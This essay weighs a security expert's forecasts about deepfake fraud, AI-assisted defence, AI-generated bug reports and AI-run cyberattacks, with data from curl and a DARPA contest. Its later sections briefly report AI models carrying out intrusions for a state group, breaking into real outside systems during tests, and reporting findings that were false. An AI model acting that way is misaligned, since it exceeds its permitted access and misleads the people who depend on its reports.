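Lessons in spotting fakes are likely to go out of date. In 2024 Prakash and the Hong Kong police advised people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, because a fake face might distort. Razorwire, a security podcast, now warns that newer deepfakes can pass the head-turning checks that banks use. Someone who still relies on the old test may trust a fake more after it passes.

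People can check a request through another channel, however convincing the fake is. Cidon says that if his wife phoned from an unknown number and begged for money, he would insist on calling her back on a different number. He also mentions family codewords, which cost nothing but require a frightened relative to remember to ask for them.

A call to verify a payment request must go to a number that the person already had or found independently. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the criminals had supplied the lawyer whom an employee could consult for reassurance. One New York investment firm escaped because its operations department stopped a $2.85 million transfer that an employee had already authorised. At Arup, a call to head office before the first payment would probably have saved the whole sum.

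So a good curriculum would spend less time on spotting blurry faces and more on habits such as hanging up and calling back. Elazari's wording seems to emphasise telling real from fake, though her point about what people should share could include both. Some lessons would also have to cover other checks, because calling back isn't always possible. Someone who sees a famous investor recommend a cryptocurrency can't phone him to check. New Hampshire's voters couldn't phone the president either, but they could have asked their local election office whether voting on Tuesday would stop them voting in November.

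## AI for defenders and the forecast of an arms race

Elazari's first known remarks on AI, in 2018, were about defence. That March she gave a keynote at a cybersecurity conference run by SIX, which had built its new security operations centre around "cognitive computing". (The team in such a centre watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.) In an interview for the company's website, she called such technology fantastic and said SIX was right to use it. "But algorithms alone won't protect us," she added. She said everyone makes dozens of security decisions a day, such as whether to click on a link or let a stranger through a door. Software could take over some of them, in her view, but people would still make mistakes, so they should "become or stay a little paranoid".

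In her August 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, Elazari said "we might actually be in an arms race" over AI for attack and defence, but that the real race was for the people who could build the next generation of systems. She thought the United States was ahead and would have to keep investing to stay there, though she gave no figures and named no rival.

The first half of the forecast was cautious, because it would come true if both sides just used AI. Other experts now also describe an arms race. Stuart Madnick, who founded a cybersecurity research group at MIT, argued in MIT Horizon's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that attackers were winning a new kind of arms race. The security writer Bruce Schneier told Google that he expected an arms race to last several years. Elazari's claim about talent was more specific and is easier to test.

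### The analyst's question

In March 2024, The CyberWire's host asked Elazari which defensive uses of AI made her optimistic. She imagined an analyst typing a question such as "are we vulnerable to CVE such and such?" (a CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability).

To answer without AI, the analyst has to find out which product and versions the flaw affects, scan for servers that run them, and check whether an attacker could reach those servers. In Elazari's example, a language model works out the steps and sends a query to each security tool. It might find one database, on one server, that nobody has updated. She said the models would first have to learn this kind of step-by-step work. She had seen a design for such a system but "not quite a demonstration".

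Elazari concluded that AI would free people in security operations centres for harder problems rather than replace them. She also concluded that it would open the profession to newcomers, since companies could hire people for their ability to work with AI instead of their years of experience. With "no-code" tools, she said, newcomers would not even have to be programmers.

A weakness in the example affects the second conclusion. If the scanner has missed a forgotten server, the model's answer will be "no", and it will look just as reliable as a correct one. An experienced analyst might remember the server, but a newcomer probably wouldn't.

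In a BigSpeak summary from 2025 or later, Elazari tells companies to scan their own networks, because they can't protect what they can't see. She also recommends bug bounties, searching for intruders who are already inside, and using AI to "augment" staff.

By February 2026 she was putting more weight on human understanding. She told The Jerusalem Post that she was a "techno-optimist", but that people who let AI build all their technology would "lose agency" and even the ability to understand it, which was why she wanted "more human hackers". She had been more relaxed about no-code tools in 2024, but the two views are compatible, since a newcomer may not have to write code as long as somebody can read it. The title of her October 2026 keynote at a cybersecurity conference in Melbourne called attacker thinking "our best defense in the AI era".

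### Machines that find and fix vulnerabilities

The best public test of AI as a defender in 2025 was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source software. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the contest so that the models could not have seen them in training.

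According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties that can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be a single step, such as proving that a flaw exists or judging someone else's report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different vulnerabilities, which is still cheap for a serious flaw. The total includes the work of several teams that found the same vulnerabilities.

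The results on real flaws were less even. The systems produced 11 patches, all for Java programs and none for programs in C, the older language used for much of the internet's basic software. The scored projects also came with the test programs that automated bug-hunting needs, which neglected software may lack.

Human expertise still mattered a lot in the contest. Trail of Bits, a security company, came second without using the most expensive reasoning models, because its experts had broken the work into small steps. But AI had written more than 90% of the code for the system that came fourth. Elazari believes the United States has a lead, but two of the top three teams combined people from the United States and South Korea, and a contest run by the Pentagon can't show how either country compares with China.

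### The flood of reports

AI has faced a harsher test in bug bounties, because people have to read the results. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 the project's bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg closed it at the end of January 2026 because of what he called "AI slop", plausible reports of flaws that did not exist.

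Then the reports got better. The figures below come from Stenberg's blog posts, mainly *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) and *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | lower | about 15% |
| 2025 | more than double earlier years | under 5% |
| From March 2026 | about double 2025 | 15–16% |

Twice as many reports with three times the success rate means roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. Almost every report now shows signs of AI. The end of the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but it can't fully explain the change. When Stenberg asked other projects, developers from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 others said they saw the same trend.

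Bug bounty schemes that still pay have had mixed results. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, one of the platforms Elazari recommended in 2019, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false or poor. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne, the other platform she named, stopped accepting submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, because AI was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them.

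Large companies are seeing the same growth. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told the Israeli news site ynet that reports of vulnerabilities in the company's software had risen ninefold since March. In the interview, *"Attack Factories" Instead of Hackers* (Kahan, 2026), he took this to mean that people were discovering five to nine times as many flaws as at the start of the year. The true increase may be smaller, because not every report describes a real flaw, as curl's 2025 figures show.

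All this makes Elazari's advice to start a bug bounty harder to follow. A bounty pays outsiders to find problems, but finding them is now easier than checking the reports and repairing the software. A company that starts one without enough staff for that work will mostly end up with a backlog of unresolved reports.

### Intrusions run by AI

Attackers have made similar progress. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

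A year later Jonathan Zanger, chief technology officer of the security company Check Point, said that AI had gone from helping with phishing emails in 2024 to being the operator "behind at least some" attacks. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered cyberattacks outpace security patches, expert warns* (2026), he gave the example of Vapor Panda, a Chinese state group that targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. He did not specify how much of that campaign the AI ran by itself. Boaz Dolev, founder of the Israeli company ClearSky, made a similar claim in October, according to *AI Has Gone from an Attack Tool to an Independent Operator of Attacks* (Hatoni, 2026).

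Some intrusions did not involve a criminal. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, notes that the same kind of tool had found holes for defenders to fix within days of such break-ins.

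Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Zanger said that the median time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack was three to four months a few years ago and was now days. This is a vendor's figure, and he used it to argue for the kind of prevention his company sells. Such a median also leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits. But the trend is plausible, since a model can read a public description of a flaw and immediately start writing an attack.

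Elazari's 2024 example looks more useful now that attackers need only days. When they needed three months, an analyst could check each server by hand. A quick answer to "are we vulnerable?" now matters much more, though defenders still have to install the patch. At the same conference as Zanger, Mo Cashman of the security company Trellix set a tighter timetable for attacks in progress. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* (2026) reports that he wants defenders to spot an attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours and decide what to do within four.

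No human team can keep that up at all hours without extensive automation. Kahan writes that AI agents are already replacing round-the-clock monitoring shifts, while Weston still thinks humans are necessary. Elazari was therefore probably too reassuring about jobs in security operations centres. Even if the experts keep their jobs, AI may eliminate the night shift, where newcomers could gain experience.

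### Is talent still the bottleneck?

Elazari had worried about a shortage of security workers since at least 2017. The usual evidence of a shortage comes from ISC2, an organisation that trains and certifies security workers. From its 2024 survey, ISC2 estimated that the world was short of 4.8 million workers, 19% more than the year before, while the workforce had grown by only 0.1%. Respondents most often blamed a lack of budget, but an organisation that can't afford to hire the people it needs doesn't have a talent problem in Elazari's sense. The survey was also too early to measure the effect of 2026's AI agents, and ISC2 benefits when more people want its certificates.

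The curl project, for example, now has enough people and machines finding its flaws but too few people to deal with them. For each report, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, and draft a public warning. He writes in *The pressure* that the project was receiving more than one report a day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

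Elazari was right that people would remain the scarce resource, but the kind of person in short supply has changed. Defenders now need people who know a program well enough to tell a real flaw from a convincing false report and to fix it without breaking anything, whereas in 2019 they needed hackers who could find what everyone else had missed. This is close to her 2026 call for people "who can understand what that technology does", though "hacker" is not the obvious name for them. AI may ease this shortage too. The contest systems could write patches, and the organisers gave more points for a patch than for proving that a flaw exists, because a patch solves the problem directly. But someone at curl would still have to check a machine's patch before releasing it to 30 billion installations.

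### Who gains more?

Attackers can use the new tools as soon as they have them, but defenders must confirm a flaw, fix it, release the new version and wait for everyone to install it, which Stenberg expects to be the slowest step. He thinks this is probably "a good time for the bad guys", who can find the same problems with the same tools. An attacker also needs to succeed only once and loses little by failing, while every false alarm takes up a defender's time. Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE told the Tel Aviv conference that a fairly sophisticated attack can now cost as little as $25, and that AI has made the old imbalance between attackers and defenders substantially worse.

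Many of the weak points are also old and ordinary. In the Jerusalem Post's *Israeli experts are warning that AI is exponentially increasing cyber threats* (2026), Ariel Litmanovich, founder of a cloud security company, lists badly configured systems, excessive permissions and weak logins. Companies used to get away with delaying these fixes. He was commenting on an open letter in which more than 150 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that attackers could now find and exploit flaws far faster than human defenders could respond. According to an earlier version, described in *We Don't Have Time* (Hatoni, 2026), there was limited time to strengthen defences. The signatories know the technology well, but many of them also sell cyber defences.

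Defenders' main advantage is that they can look for flaws before attackers do. A company can run the best models on its code before releasing it, and one fix protects every customer who updates. A comment under *High-Quality Chaos* cites Mozilla, which had searched Firefox with Anthropic's Mythos model and concluded that defects are finite and that finding them all is becoming possible. Another reader said Mozilla had fixed 271. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, added that his project was fixing bugs more than ten years old, some of which attackers might already have known about. He expected fewer emergency releases once the backlog was gone.

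Curl's record is encouraging. Despite the flood of reports, every vulnerability found there since the last serious one, in October 2023, has been of low or medium severity. Mythos found one minor problem in its first scan. Developers keep adding new code, and with it new flaws, but they can now check that code with AI before release, which makes this less of a concern than it used to be.

Defenders have the better long-term case for software that skilled people maintain and users regularly update. For everything else, attackers are likely to gain more, at least for the next few years. Curl falls into both groups, because a fix by Stenberg's team doesn't protect an old printer that uses it until the manufacturer sends out an update. The outcome therefore depends less on whose AI is better than on how quickly organisations install fixes and retire equipment that no longer gets them. Elazari's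 advice about visibility is useful here because a company has to know about the printer before it can replace it.

### The ransomware forecast

Elazari's record on ransomware is a reason for caution about her more specific claims. She called it "a big problem" in the 2018 SIX interview. In the 2019 interview that contained the arms-race forecast, she ranked it below cryptojacking, partly because victims were restoring data from backups instead of paying. By late 2021 she had reversed that judgement.

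According to BigSpeak's summary, Elazari says that victims paid ransomware gangs more than $1 billion in 2024. The amount is about right, but the year is probably wrong. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated in early 2025 that the gangs received about $814 million in 2024, down from a record $1.25 billion in 2023. Such estimates tend to rise as investigators identify more of the gangs' accounts, so a 2024 total above $1 billion is possible. The wording is BigSpeak's, and the bureau may have attached the wrong year to a figure Elazari gave correctly.

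In 2019 Elazari wrongly assumed that backups would solve the problem of ransomware. Gangs began copying victims' files before encrypting them, and threatened to publish the copies if nobody paid. Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen files. In the same interview she had warned that criminals "are always evolving", and this proved more accurate about the future of ransomware than her judgement of what it was worth.
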